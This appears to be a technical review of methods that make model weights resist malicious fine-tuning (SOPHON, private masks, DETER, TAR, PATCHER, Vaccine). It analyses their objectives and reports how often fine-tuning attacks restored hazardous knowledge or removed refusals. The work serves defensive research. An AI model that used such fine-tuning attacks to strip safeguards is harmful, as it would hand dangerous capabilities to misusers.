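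Deng and colleagues repeated the test on four more image datasets. Across all five, SOPHON models reached between 8.8% and 19.6% accuracy after fine-tuning, while models trained from scratch reached between 46.3% and 98.4%. Of five classifier architectures, protection was weakest on VGG, which reached 18.0% after fine-tuning, compared with 78.8% from scratch. Protection lowered accuracy on the original task by 3.4 to 4.2 points. Deng and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to keep their original accuracy while resisting fine-tuning. The larger models did have higher original-task accuracy after protection, but most of that gap existed before it.

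On MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed digits), the adversary's fine-tuned model was almost certainly giving the same answer for every image. Its accuracy stayed at 11.3% and 19.6%, respectively, for most or all of the run, with no variation between random seeds. Those are roughly the shares of the digit 1, the most common digit, in the two test sets.

At low learning rates on CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 1%. Guessing among ten equally common classes would give 10%, so scoring 1% requires some information about which class is correct. MLAC's calibration step was designed to penalize this kind of hidden information, and SOPHON has no such step. But a new final layer trained on the protected features barely beat guessing, so the evidence that the model retains this information is mixed.

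### Longer runs and other optimizers

Most of these tests used momentum, although SOPHON simulates fine-tuning with Adam. With momentum or a close variant called Nesterov, accuracy stayed near 10% for all 20 epochs. Three optimizers that rescale the step for each weight did better:

| Optimizer | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs | From scratch, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 22.2% | 49.8% | 64.2% |
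| Adadelta | 56.4% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| Adam | 50.2% | 75.6% | 63.5% |

With Adam, accuracy was still 10.0% after 10 epochs, then reached 23.2% after 15 and 50.2% after 20. This looks like a finite plateau, which Adam would cross much sooner than momentum. Deng and colleagues instead suggest that the weights sit in a hard-to-escape local optimum, but this is unconfirmed because they did not measure the gradients or the curvature. A plateau better explains the difference between optimizers, because it is not obvious why Adam would escape an optimum deep enough to hold momentum for 5,000 steps.

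By the stricter definition, the defense eventually failed in two of these tests. Deng and colleagues report that the adversary outperformed training from scratch by 10.1 to 13.4 points, but needed about ten times as much training. The obstruction still lasted much longer than the simulation, since ten epochs are about 2,500 updates and the inner loop had only 50.

Changing the batch size made almost no difference. Learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.001 also left accuracy at or below 10%. At 0.01, accuracy averaged 39.2% with a standard deviation of 34.8 points across five seeds, so the protection must have failed in some runs. The original model's accuracy varied nearly as much at that rate.

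### The diffusion model

For generation, Deng and colleagues pretrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and restricted it on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces. A lower loss means better denoising. The results in *SOPHON* for the face images are:

| Starting weights | At release | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (from scratch) | – | 0.614 | 0.490 | 0.479 |
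| Original model | 0.477 | 0.457 | 0.447 | 0.445 |
| SOPHON | 0.990 | 0.913 | 0.842 | 0.705 |

After 20 epochs, the protected model was still worse than a new model after one epoch. The loss on the original images rose only from 0.478 to 0.500. The starting loss of 0.990 makes sense if the reported loss is averaged over pixels, because the added noise has variance 1 and a model that always predicts zero noise would score about 1. The loss was still falling when the test ended, so the table shows a delay of at least 20 epochs and no sign of the loss levelling off. Results were similar on a second set of faces, FFHQ, which brings the total to seven restricted tasks. The diffusion model is the sixth architecture.

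Hong and colleagues later tested SOPHON and four non-transferable learning methods against 15 attacks and found their robustness unsatisfactory overall. They also point out that the SOPHON paper did not evaluate whether the protection survives fine-tuning on the original task's data, which an ordinary user may do with no harmful intent. Deng and colleagues did not test SOPHON on language models either; the attempt to adapt it to them is part of the work on entropy losses.

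### A private mask during pretraining

SOPHON starts from a finished model and needs examples of whatever the defender wants to block. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tries to remove the need for such examples by changing pretraining. Its method, Private Mask Pre-Training, aims to make every kind of unauthorized fine-tuning less effective.

The defender first trains the model briefly and ranks all weights by the size of their gradients. The top 70% form a mask, which the defender fixes once it has barely changed for several consecutive steps. During the rest of pretraining, the defender updates only the weights in the mask. The other 30% keep the values they had at the start, but the model still uses them to compute its outputs. The defender then publishes all the weights and keeps the mask secret. An authorized user gets the mask and fine-tunes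 only the weights in it, while anyone else will normally update all the weights.

Wang and colleagues argue that updating all the weights moves the model in steep, unfamiliar directions. They assume that pretraining has flattened the loss along the weights in the mask, but that the loss still curves upward along the frozen ones. In their plots, the loss stays flat along one random direction inside the mask but rises sharply after a very small move along one random direction through the full weight space.

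Their proposition goes further, claiming that one small fine-tuning step raises the pretraining loss on average by at least cη², where η is the learning rate and c is a positive constant. The proof sketch does not establish this. It expands the change in loss as

−η⟨∇L_pre, g⟩ + ½η² gᵀHg

where g is the fine-tuning gradient and H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. Wang and colleagues note that the first term has no guaranteed sign, yet for small η it outweighs the second. Take one frozen weight w at 0 with loss ½(w − 1)², and suppose that fine-tuning pushes it in the same direction as pretraining would have. With η = 0.1, the first term lowers the loss by 0.1 and the curvature adds back only 0.005. Frozen weights that never reached their best values may offer the adversary room to improve.

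The proposition also concerns the pretraining loss. Even if it held, it would show that fine-tuning worsens the model's performance on the pretraining task, not that the model fails to learn the new one.

In the experiments, the adversary still learned, but less. Wang and colleagues pretrained a TinyLlama-architecture model with about 1.1 billion weights, then fine-tuned it separately on each task in GLUE, a standard set of English-understanding tests. The table gives accuracy on four of these tasks when fine-tuning could change all the weights.

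| Task | Masked, before | Masked, after | Ordinary pretraining, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50.8% | 76.0% | 83.1% |
| QNLI (question answering) | 50.7% | 63.8% | 79.4% |
| MNLI (inference, three labels) | 32.8% | 59.5% | 71.2% |
| RTE (inference, two labels) | 53.8% | 46.6% | 54.2% |

Changing the learning rate or the number of epochs did not close the gap. A random mask of the same size left the model easier to fine-tune on most tasks, which suggests that the effect depends on which weights are frozen, not just how many.

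The claim that masking preserves the base model has weaker support. Most of the scores before fine-tuning are close to chance, with or without the mask, so there was little ability to lose. Pretraining used 20,000 updates, each on 32 sequences of 256 tokens, for a total of about 164 million tokens, or 0.15 tokens per weight. Wang and colleagues also give no result for fine-tuning from random weights, so the tests cannot show whether the model is non-fine-tunable as Deng and colleagues define it.

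The method has a different drawback from SOPHON's, because the ability to fine-tune depends on having the mask. A hospital without it faces the same obstacle as an adversary, and anyone who obtains it, including an adversary, can fine-tune as an authorized user would.

### DETER and tokens to parity

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also intervenes during pretraining, but it specifies the material to suppress. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier ranks the documents in a web corpus by medical content, and the defender removes the highest-ranked ones, which contain 20% of all tokens. The most medical of these, making up 5% of the corpus, serve as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary steps, training includes one step that raises the loss on these examples, at three to five times the current learning rate. The method adds about 2% to the compute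 and has no inner loop.

The adversary fine-tunes on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers. Glarou and Jaggi take the loss on unseen PubMed text of a model pretrained on the unfiltered corpus, and count how many fine-tuning tokens each defended model needs to match it. They divide this number by the one for a model that had only the filtering:

resistance = tokens to parity with suppression ÷ tokens to parity with filtering alone

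A ratio of 1 means that suppression added nothing. For each model, the adversary gets the learning rate that reaches parity fastest.

| Model size | Filtering alone | DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13M tokens | 0.39M tokens | 3.05 |
| 224M | 0.12M | 0.47M | 4.07 |
| 521M | 0.12M | 1.58M | 13.53 |
| 1,030M | 0.10M | 2.09M | 20.36 |

At the largest size, the loss on ordinary retained text was only 0.01 higher than for the unfiltered model. The loss on exam questions in biology, the closest neighboring subject, rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. Each model was pretrained on about 20 tokens per weight, well over a hundred times the ratio in the masking experiments, so these measurements of retained ability are more informative.

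The large ratio compares two small numbers. Each fine-tuning update used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered 1,030M model reached parity in about two and a half updates and the suppressed one in about 51. Those 51 updates used 0.010% as many tokens as pretraining. Every model reached parity. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so the table does not show how much the ratio would vary between pretraining runs.

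It is still unclear what obstructs the adversary's gradient steps. Glarou and Jaggi measured how the loss fell but not the gradients or curvature, and they leave the mechanism to future work. Their results do rule out the explanation that fine-tuning takes longer only because it starts from a higher loss. When pretraining and suppression shared the optimizer's running averages, a 224M model started with a medical loss 25.23 above the unfiltered model's. With separate averages, it started only 8.11 above but resisted fine-tuning for longer, with a ratio of 3.35 against 2.47. Most of the extra loss in the shared version vanished within the first few steps.

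The timing of suppression seems to matter a lot. Raising the loss on the same documents after pretraining, with a penalty to protect general ability, gave the 521M model a ratio of only about 1.05. RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of the target text, gave 1.40. Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining raised the ratio from 13.53 to 16.01, but it also hurt biology more.

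Glarou and Jaggi got these results with negated cross-entropy, the loss that Deng and colleagues had abandoned as unstable. On the 113M model, it gave a better trade-off between resistance and general loss than six alternatives, including one that stops lowering a token's probability once it is below that of a uniform guess and another that moves the whole prediction toward uniform. The 50 ordinary steps between suppression steps may let the model recover enough that an unbounded loss does less harm than it did in SOPHON, which alternates ordinary and suppression steps one for one.

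Parity on PubMed text also does not mean all the medical ability has returned. When the suppressed 521M model first matched the unfiltered model's PubMed loss, its loss on medical exam questions was still 2.32 higher, compared with 1.54 higher for the filtered model when it reached parity. An adversary who wanted a model that answers medical questions would therefore need more fine-tuning than it takes to reach parity on PubMed.

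## TAR: maximizing entropy after simulated fine-tuning

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, applies simulated fine-tuning to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model about 2,000 times the size of the one in the MLAC experiment. Tamirisa and colleagues released it in 2024 and published the final version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. TAR keeps MLAC's two nested loops but changes the outer loss. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues note in *A Few Steps Further* (2026) that later re-tests overturned some of the original conclusions.

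The restricted task is answering expert questions in biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity, and Tamirisa and colleagues train a separate defended model for each subject. They assume an adversary who will run about 500 fine-tuning steps, and exclude anyone who can use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute.

### An ordinary safeguard first

TAR starts by giving the model a safeguard that does not need to resist fine-tuning. For the three knowledge subjects, this is a method called Random Mapping. It assigns every token a fixed random vector, then trains the model on restricted text until its hidden states line up with those vectors. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model passes from one layer to the next for each token. If h is the hidden state and r is the random vector, the loss for that token is

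1 − |h·r| / (‖h‖‖r‖)

which is zero when the two point along the same line. Ordinary cross-entropy on retained text is added to protect the model's other abilities.

Random Mapping hides the knowledge but barely prevents fine-tuning from recovering it. On the biology questions, it lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning then raised accuracy back to 61.6% on average.

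### One round of TAR

The second phase repeats these steps 750 times:

1. The defender copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 0.00002 or 0.00004. The training text varies between rounds.
2. At regular points along this run, the defender measures the tamper-resistance loss, which is the negative entropy of the copy's predictions on restricted text. This text comes from a 20% share that the simulated adversary never trains on.
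3. The defender averages the gradients of that loss to get g_TR.
4. The defender computes the gradient g_retain of a separate retain loss at the original weights.
5. The original weights move by θ ← θ − η(λ_TR·g_TR + λ_retain·g_retain).

The outer learning rate η is 0.00002 and λ_retain is 1. The tamper-resistance weight λ_TR is 4 for biology and cybersecurity and 3 for chemistry.

The retain loss has two terms:

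L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

L_LM is cross-entropy on retained text x. The second term penalizes any change in the hidden states on that text, relative to a fixed reference copy of the model. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct next token, so the model's internal computation could change a lot with little effect on that loss. The hidden-state term restricts the outer loop's updates much more. In the paper's formula, the reference is the model after Random Mapping, but the pseudocode uses the model before it.

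Step 3 needs a gradient through 64 steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues write the fine-tuned weights as θ + δ, where δ is the total displacement, and treat δ as a constant. This straight-through estimator is equivalent here to the first-order approximation. It drops all 64 Hessian factors from the exact meta-gradient, so TAR has no protection against the sign errors that this approximation can make in steep directions.

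The defender also wants the obstruction to hold at every stage of a run. Simulating separate runs of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps would take 544 steps. TAR instead runs one 64-step trajectory and treats every fourth step as the end of a separate run, covering the same 16 lengths in 64 steps. The 16 results are not independent, because they share early steps. Even with this saving, 750 rounds of one trajectory each take 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps, and the researchers trained on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

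### Entropy instead of cross-entropy

Tamirisa and colleagues first tried maximizing the adversary's own cross-entropy loss, as MLAC does. This can cause divergence, and they also found that the outer loop learned to make the loss explode in the first few inner steps. The loss at later steps stayed low, so the simulated adversary recovered.

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the possible tokens:

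H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is highest when every token has the same probability. For Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is ln 128,256, or about 11.76. When the defender maximized entropy at the fine-tuned weights, entropy eventually stayed high at every step of the simulated fine-tuning run.

An example with four tokens helps explain the difference. The table lists the probability of the correct token first. Each gradient column gives the length of the gradient with respect to the four logits (raw scores).

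| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Gradient of cross-entropy | Entropy | Gradient of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Confidently wrong: 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Confidently right: 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.035 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Suppose the model is confidently wrong early in a simulated run and confidently right by the end. A defender who maximizes cross-entropy gets a gradient of 1.39 from the early point and 0.035 from the late one. The early point, where the adversary is already failing, therefore has 40 times as much influence on the outer update as the late one, where the adversary has succeeded. If the defender maximizes entropy instead, the two points have equal influence. Once the early predictions are uniform, their gradient is zero, and the remaining gradient comes from the later steps.

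This explanation is an inference from the formulas; Tamirisa and colleagues report the pattern without deriving it. It also has to account for the cap on the loss in the cross-entropy run they plotted. The cap should prevent divergence, because it stops the defender from pushing already-wrong predictions further. But it doesn't strengthen the weak gradient from the late, confidently right predictions, so the adversary's recovery could still go largely uncorrected.

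A uniform prediction also contains no information about which token is correct, so an adversary cannot recover the answer by relabelling the outputs. MLAC's calibration step guards against the same trick. SOPHON's divergence from uniform has the same optimum as TAR's entropy maximization, but it measures the gap between the model's prediction and the uniform distribution in the opposite direction.

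### What obstructs the adversary

The adversary still trains on cross-entropy, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the output scores stays large when the prediction is uniform. Its length is 0.87 in the four-token example and √(1 − 1/V) for a vocabulary of V tokens. For Llama-3 that is almost 1, and the largest possible value is about 1.41. The adversary therefore still gets a strong signal about which scores to raise. If fine-tuning stalls, something in the weights below the output must prevent that signal from producing useful updates.

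Tamirisa and colleagues measured the adversary's loss and entropy over a long run. On a model with a conventional unlearning safeguard, LLMU, the adversary's loss fell in under 20 steps to the level where the knowledge returns. On the TAR model, entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps. The loss then stopped falling and never went below 7 over 1,000 steps. If entropy dropped after step 200, as this description implies, the loss stayed high even when the predictions were no longer uniform. The uniform output would then be more a sign of the obstruction than its cause.

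One possible cause of the plateau is that the hidden states no longer distinguish between contexts. The output layer multiplies a weight matrix by the hidden state h to compute its scores, and the gradient on that matrix is (p − y)hᵀ, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y marks the correct token. If h is nearly the same for every context, averaging this gradient over a batch mostly teaches the model which tokens are common. The loss would fall from 11.76 to the level that token frequencies alone can reach, then level off. This explanation is a guess, but comparing the plateau with the loss of a model that ignores context would be a simple way to test it.

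That guess doesn't explain why the earlier layers do not quickly learn to separate contexts again. Small gradients alone are probably not the reason, because AdamW rescales them. The gradients from different batches might point in conflicting directions, or high curvature might make the steps overshoot. Neither the weight gradients nor the curvature was measured, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Zloczower and colleagues likewise treat a nearly flat stretch of loss as one possible mechanism for defenses of this kind, and nobody has established that it applies to all of them.

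Comparisons with simpler methods narrow the question somewhat. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, average |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random Mapping only | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Entropy maximized without simulated fine-tuning | 33.2% | 65.8% |
| Simulated fine-tuning without Random Mapping | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Full TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% |

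Nearly all of TAR's resistance comes from maximizing entropy at the weights that simulated fine-tuning produces. Neither scrambling hidden states nor making outputs uniform at release gives much protection by itself. Random Mapping mainly lowers accuracy before the adversary starts fine-tuning. Without it, the model oddly answers fewer restricted questions after fine-tuning than before.

Part of TAR's effect also seems to come from the adversary's fine-tuning damaging the model generally. Where TAR kept restricted accuracy low after fine-tuning, accuracy on the retained subjects was low too. This makes the low restricted score harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer answer any multiple-choice question will score 25% on biology whether or not its biology knowledge is recoverable.

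### Results in three subjects

The main test used the WMDP benchmark, 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge related to hazardous subjects without directly asking for hazardous information. Retained accuracy is the model's score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, excluding the subjects closest to the restricted one. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned each model with 26 recipes in biology and 24 in each of the other two subjects, for 500 steps each, and repeated every recipe with three random seeds.

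| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted accuracy, no defense | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR, before fine-tuning | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after fine-tuning | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Best other main baseline, after fine-tuning | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| Retained accuracy, no defense | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Retained accuracy, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

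Biology is the most informative column because the undefended model scores 45.5 points above chance there. TAR removes more than three quarters of that advantage. In the other two subjects, the undefended model scores much closer to chance, so a defense has less to remove.

TAR reduced retained accuracy by 10.6 points on average, before any fine-tuning. The defender can reduce this loss by accepting weaker protection. In biology, lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 raised retained accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised restricted accuracy after fine-tuning from 35.2% to 39.9%. The smaller weight therefore kept most of the resistance with well under half the loss in retained accuracy, so it looks like the better choice for many uses.

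The averages also make the defense look stronger than it is because they include failed attacks, whereas Henderson and colleagues judged a block by the adversary's best recipe. Two of the 26 biology recipes trained only on retained text, and four used optimizers other than AdamW at learning rates typical of AdamW, so those four may have changed the weights very little. The comparison between methods is still fair because the baselines were tested with the same recipes, but 35.2% does not measure what a determined adversary would reach.

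The obstruction lasted far beyond the simulation. The inner loop had 64 steps, and the test runs had 500. Tamirisa and colleagues also compared inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and found that longer loops produced higher and longer plateaus. The same happened with MLAC at a much smaller scale.

TAR's developers corrected two errors after its first release. The retained training data contained a good deal of restricted material, which left the knowledge accessible through certain inputs. A software library had also overridden their random seeds, so the test runs shuffled the data only in orders already used to train the defense. They cleaned the data and retrained the models. With the seeding corrected, the plateau held for 500 steps across five shuffling orders, then became erratic.

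Honest users can still fine-tune a TAR model in some cases. Two epochs of training on economics text raised the biology-restricted model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on restricted biology questions rose by only 2 points. But economics has little overlap with biology, and this test used a learning rate ten times lower than most of the adversaries did. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that users whose data contains restricted material may end up with a poorly performing model. Hospitals are likely to be among them, since medical notes could easily overlap with the biology text that TAR trains against.

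### MLAC and SOPHON on the same model

Tamirisa and colleagues adapted two earlier methods, MLAC and SOPHON, to Llama-3-8B to compare them with TAR. For MLAC, they negated the cross-entropy loss and capped it at 11.76, the loss of a uniform prediction. For SOPHON, they alternated ordinary and suppression steps and used inverse cross-entropy.

| Subject | Method | Retained accuracy | Restricted, before | Restricted, after |
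|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | MLAC | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| | SOPHON | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | MLAC | 47.8% | 29.9% | 33.6% |
| | SOPHON | 23.3% | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | MLAC | 36.0% | 26.6% | 35.1% |
| | SOPHON | 24.4% | 24.6% | 30.4% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

SOPHON's low scores after fine-tuning are not evidence of resistance here, because the adaptation had already destroyed the model before the adversary fine-tuned it. Its retained accuracy is about the same as random guessing. Despite heavy tuning, SOPHON did not converge to a usable model.

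The MLAC rows are more useful. The capped version of MLAC did worse than TAR on every measure in all three subjects, although the gaps in restricted accuracy before fine-tuning are small. In biology, the adversary reached 50.6% against capped MLAC and 35.2% against TAR. This supports the case for entropy, but the two methods may differ in more than the outer loss. TAR's developers also adapted MLAC themselves, and they had less reason to perfect a competing method.

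### Refusal is harder

TAR did much less for refusals. Here the defender wants the model to go on declining harmful requests after someone has fine-tuned it on compliant answers. Maximizing entropy would make little sense, since the model has to write a coherent refusal. Tamirisa and colleagues used the loss from direct preference optimization, or DPO, a standard method for training a model to prefer one answer over another:

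L_DPO = −ln σ(β[ln(π(r)/π_ref(r)) − ln(π(c)/π_ref(c))])

Here r is a refusal and c is a compliant answer to the same harmful request. π is the model's probability of giving an answer after the simulated run, and π_ref is the original model's. β is a scaling constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If fine-tuning makes both the compliant answer and the refusal a thousand times more probable, the loss stays the same. It can therefore be low while the adversary's cross-entropy on compliant answers falls unimpeded. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that this objective does not necessarily flatten the adversary's loss.

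The defender ran 100 outer steps, again with 64-step adversaries. By the end, the model almost always preferred the refusal throughout the simulated run. The test adversaries then fine-tuned it for ten epochs on a different set of 541 harmful conversations, or about 170 updates at the usual batch size. Afterward, harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded 63.9% of the time on average according to the paper's tables, or 61.7% according to its text. For the same model without TAR, the figure was 72.5%.

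TAR also made the released model less safe before any fine-tuning. Harmful requests succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 14.7% against the original. Its score for conversation quality on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, fell from 8.1 to 6.3. The success on simulated runs evidently did not carry over well to new data, or to answers that the model writes itself instead of choosing between two given ones.

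### Unfamiliar adversaries

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied against some fine-tuning methods and learning rates unlike those used in training. They argue that a defender can close such gaps by adding the missing attack to the simulation. In their example, a type of fine-tuning that had broken earlier versions of TAR brought biology accuracy back to 58.7%. After the defender included a 64-step version of it in training, accuracy reached only 29.7% under a 500-step attack of the same type. Average accuracy across all 26 recipes also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%.

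This shows that the method can be trained to fix a known failure, and that the fix extends to longer runs. It is less reassuring about failures that nobody has found yet. The defender can patch the model only before release, while the adversary can look for gaps for years afterward. Zloczower and colleagues make a similar point about attack length. The adversary chooses a training budget after the defender has committed, so a lasting defense must hold at larger budgets than those it was trained against.

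### Longer simulated attacks

TAR could simulate longer runs, but it would need a new one for every outer update. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a method that uses less computation. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the displacement δ, which the paper calls an attack vector. The defender then reuses that vector for 1,000 updates before computing another. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 simulated steps for 15,000 defensive updates, or 0.3 simulated steps per update, compared with 64 in TAR.

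The outer loss is also simpler:

L_def(θ) = α·L_CE(θ + δ, safe) + (1 − α)·L_CE(θ, safe)

L_CE(·, safe) is the cross-entropy of safe answers to harmful requests, and α is 0.5. The defender lowers this loss, which cannot go below zero, so the divergence seen with negated cross-entropy does not arise in the same form. Training was still unstable when α was very large. The formula has no term that raises the loss on harmful answers, but the researchers found that this loss was higher during simulated attacks than for a model with ordinary safety training.

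A theoretical bound gives a reason to lengthen the simulation. Let T_train and T_test be the numbers of steps in the simulated and real attacks. For plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, the relative error in the defender's gradient is at most about

η[M₋·T_test + M₊·G·(T_test − T_train)]

M₋ and M₊ are the smoothness constants of the adversary's and defender's losses, and G limits how large the adversary's gradient can be relative to the defender's. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first term comes from the first-order approximation and remains even when the two runs have equal length. With η = 0.00001 and T_test = 2,000, it equals 0.02·M₋, so the bound stops guaranteeing a useful update once M₋ exceeds 50. The argument also assumes that the defender simulates the attack on the adversary's own data, and the experiments used AdamW, so the bound is more useful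 as motivation for the method than as a prediction of how well it works.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for 2,000 steps on a mix of harmful and ordinary examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests on three benchmarks that succeeded afterward.

| Training before release | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
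| TAR, re-run | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

TAR did worse here than ordinary safety training, but the re-run used its refusal version with the DPO loss, so the result isn't evidence about the entropy version. The re-run also set λ_TR to 4, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues used 0.1 for refusals. On Llama-3-8B, the researchers instead tested the officially released TAR model. It beat ordinary safety training on two of the three benchmarks, and PATCHER beat both on all three.

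Simulating 50 steps of fine-tuning gave little protection. Results improved quickly up to 300 steps, but the gains shrank beyond that, perhaps because the simulated run drifts away from what a real adversary's data would produce. Reusing each vector for 200 updates instead of 1,000 cut attack success on AdvBench from 18.2% to 8.8%. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training and used about a quarter more memory.

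The size of the improvement depends heavily on which language model judges whether answers are harmful. In the main results, which use Qwen3-Max as the judge, PATCHER lowered the average success rate over the three benchmarks from 51.1% to 20.9%. When four other language models judged the same test, ordinary safety training averaged between 13.5% and 21.6%, and PATCHER was only 3.3 to 5.7 points better. All five judges ranked PATCHER first.

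Unfamiliar adversaries also remain a problem. Under one change to the fine-tuning settings, harmful requests succeeded 64.4% of the time against PATCHER, compared with 79.9% for ordinary safety training. The paper suggests simulating a wider variety of adversaries, as Tamirisa and colleagues had proposed.

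## Vaccine and Booster: alignment training under perturbation

TAR is meant to protect weights that anyone can download. Vaccine and Booster are meant for fine-tuning services, where the provider keeps the weights, trains on examples a user uploads, and hosts the result. This adversary is weaker than TAR's because the user controls only the data, while the provider, as the defender, chooses the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps.

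Before opening the service, the provider aligns the model by training it on harmful requests paired with safe answers. A user then submits a dataset in which, say, 90% of the examples teach an ordinary task and 10% pair harmful requests with compliant answers. The user may include the harmful examples deliberately or by accident. Fine-tuning on the mixture weakens the refusals but barely changes accuracy on the ordinary task, so a provider who checks only that accuracy will not notice the damage.

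Vaccine and Booster change only the alignment stage, so the provider applies them once, whereas a defense applied during fine-tuning adds computation to every job. Both papers assume that the provider cannot reliably filter out harmful examples. They report accuracy on the user's task and a harmful score, the share of answers to unseen harmful requests that a moderation model classifies as unsafe. Customers expect a working model, so a defense that made the model collapse would fail in this setting.

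### Harmful embedding drift

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) looked for the cause of the lost refusals in the model's hidden embeddings, which they define as the outputs of its attention layers, the layers that combine information from different tokens. They ran the alignment examples through the model before and after user fine-tuning and measured the length of the difference between the two sets of embeddings. They call this difference harmful embedding drift.

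To see where it comes from, write an attention layer's output as Wx, where x is its input and W a weight matrix. If fine-tuning adds a change W̃ to the matrix, the output becomes

(W + W̃)x = Wx + W̃x

and W̃x is the drift. This formula keeps x fixed. In a deep model x shifts too, because the earlier layers have also changed.

Drift grew as the share of harmful data rose. In one run, drift began to rise at about step 1,000 and the loss on the alignment examples at about step 1,500. This order fits the explanation that drift damages alignment but does not prove it, because any training that changes a model's answers must also change some of its hidden embeddings. Drift could therefore be a result of the lost alignment. Three of the same researchers later developed Booster, which is based on the idea that the weight updates from harmful examples cause the damage.

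### The worst-case perturbation

Vaccine trains the model to give safe answers even when something has shifted its embeddings. It solves a minimax problem:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σᵢ L(f_w,ε(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here w is the model's weights, xᵢ is a harmful request and yᵢ is its safe answer. The perturbation ε has one part, ε_l, for each layer l, and f_w,ε is the model with those parts added to its embeddings. The inner problem is to find the perturbation, of total length at most ρ, that most increases the loss on the safe answers. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the loss stays low under that perturbation.

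Solving the inner problem exactly would be expensive, so Huang and colleagues replace the loss with its linear approximation:

L(w, ε) ≈ L(w, 0) + Σ_l ε_l · ∇_l L

where ∇_l L is the gradient with respect to layer l's embedding. A linear function over a ball is largest in the direction of its gradient, which gives a closed form:

ε_l* = ρ ∇_l L / ‖(∇₁L, …, ∇_L L)‖

The denominator is the length of all the layers' gradients joined into one vector. If two layers have gradients of lengths 3 and 4, the joint length is 5. With ρ = 2, the more sensitive layer receives a perturbation of length 1.6, the other receives one of length 1.2, and the approximate loss rises by 10.

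Each training step takes two forward and backward passes. The first pass finds the embedding gradients, from which Vaccine computes ε*. The second pass runs the same examples with ε* added at every layer, and the optimizer applies the resulting weight gradient to the original weights. On Llama-2-7B, this roughly doubled the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, and added about 0.1 gigabytes of memory.

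Substituting ε* into the linear approximation gives a worst-case loss of about L + ρ‖∇L‖, where the gradient is taken with respect to the embeddings. Vaccine therefore makes the safe-answer loss less sensitive to changes in the embeddings. It uses no harmful answers and never computes the gradient an adversary would follow. It can still obstruct that adversary, because the more probability the model gives to refusing a request, the less is left for complying with it. As long as the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.9, any other first token has a probability of at most 0.1, and therefore a cross-entropy of at least 2.3.

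### Vaccine's results in 2024

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. The user data consisted of 1,000 examples, mostly from SST-2, where the task is to label sentences as positive or negative.

| Harmful share of user data | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Harmful score, Vaccine | Accuracy, ordinary alignment | Accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
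| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

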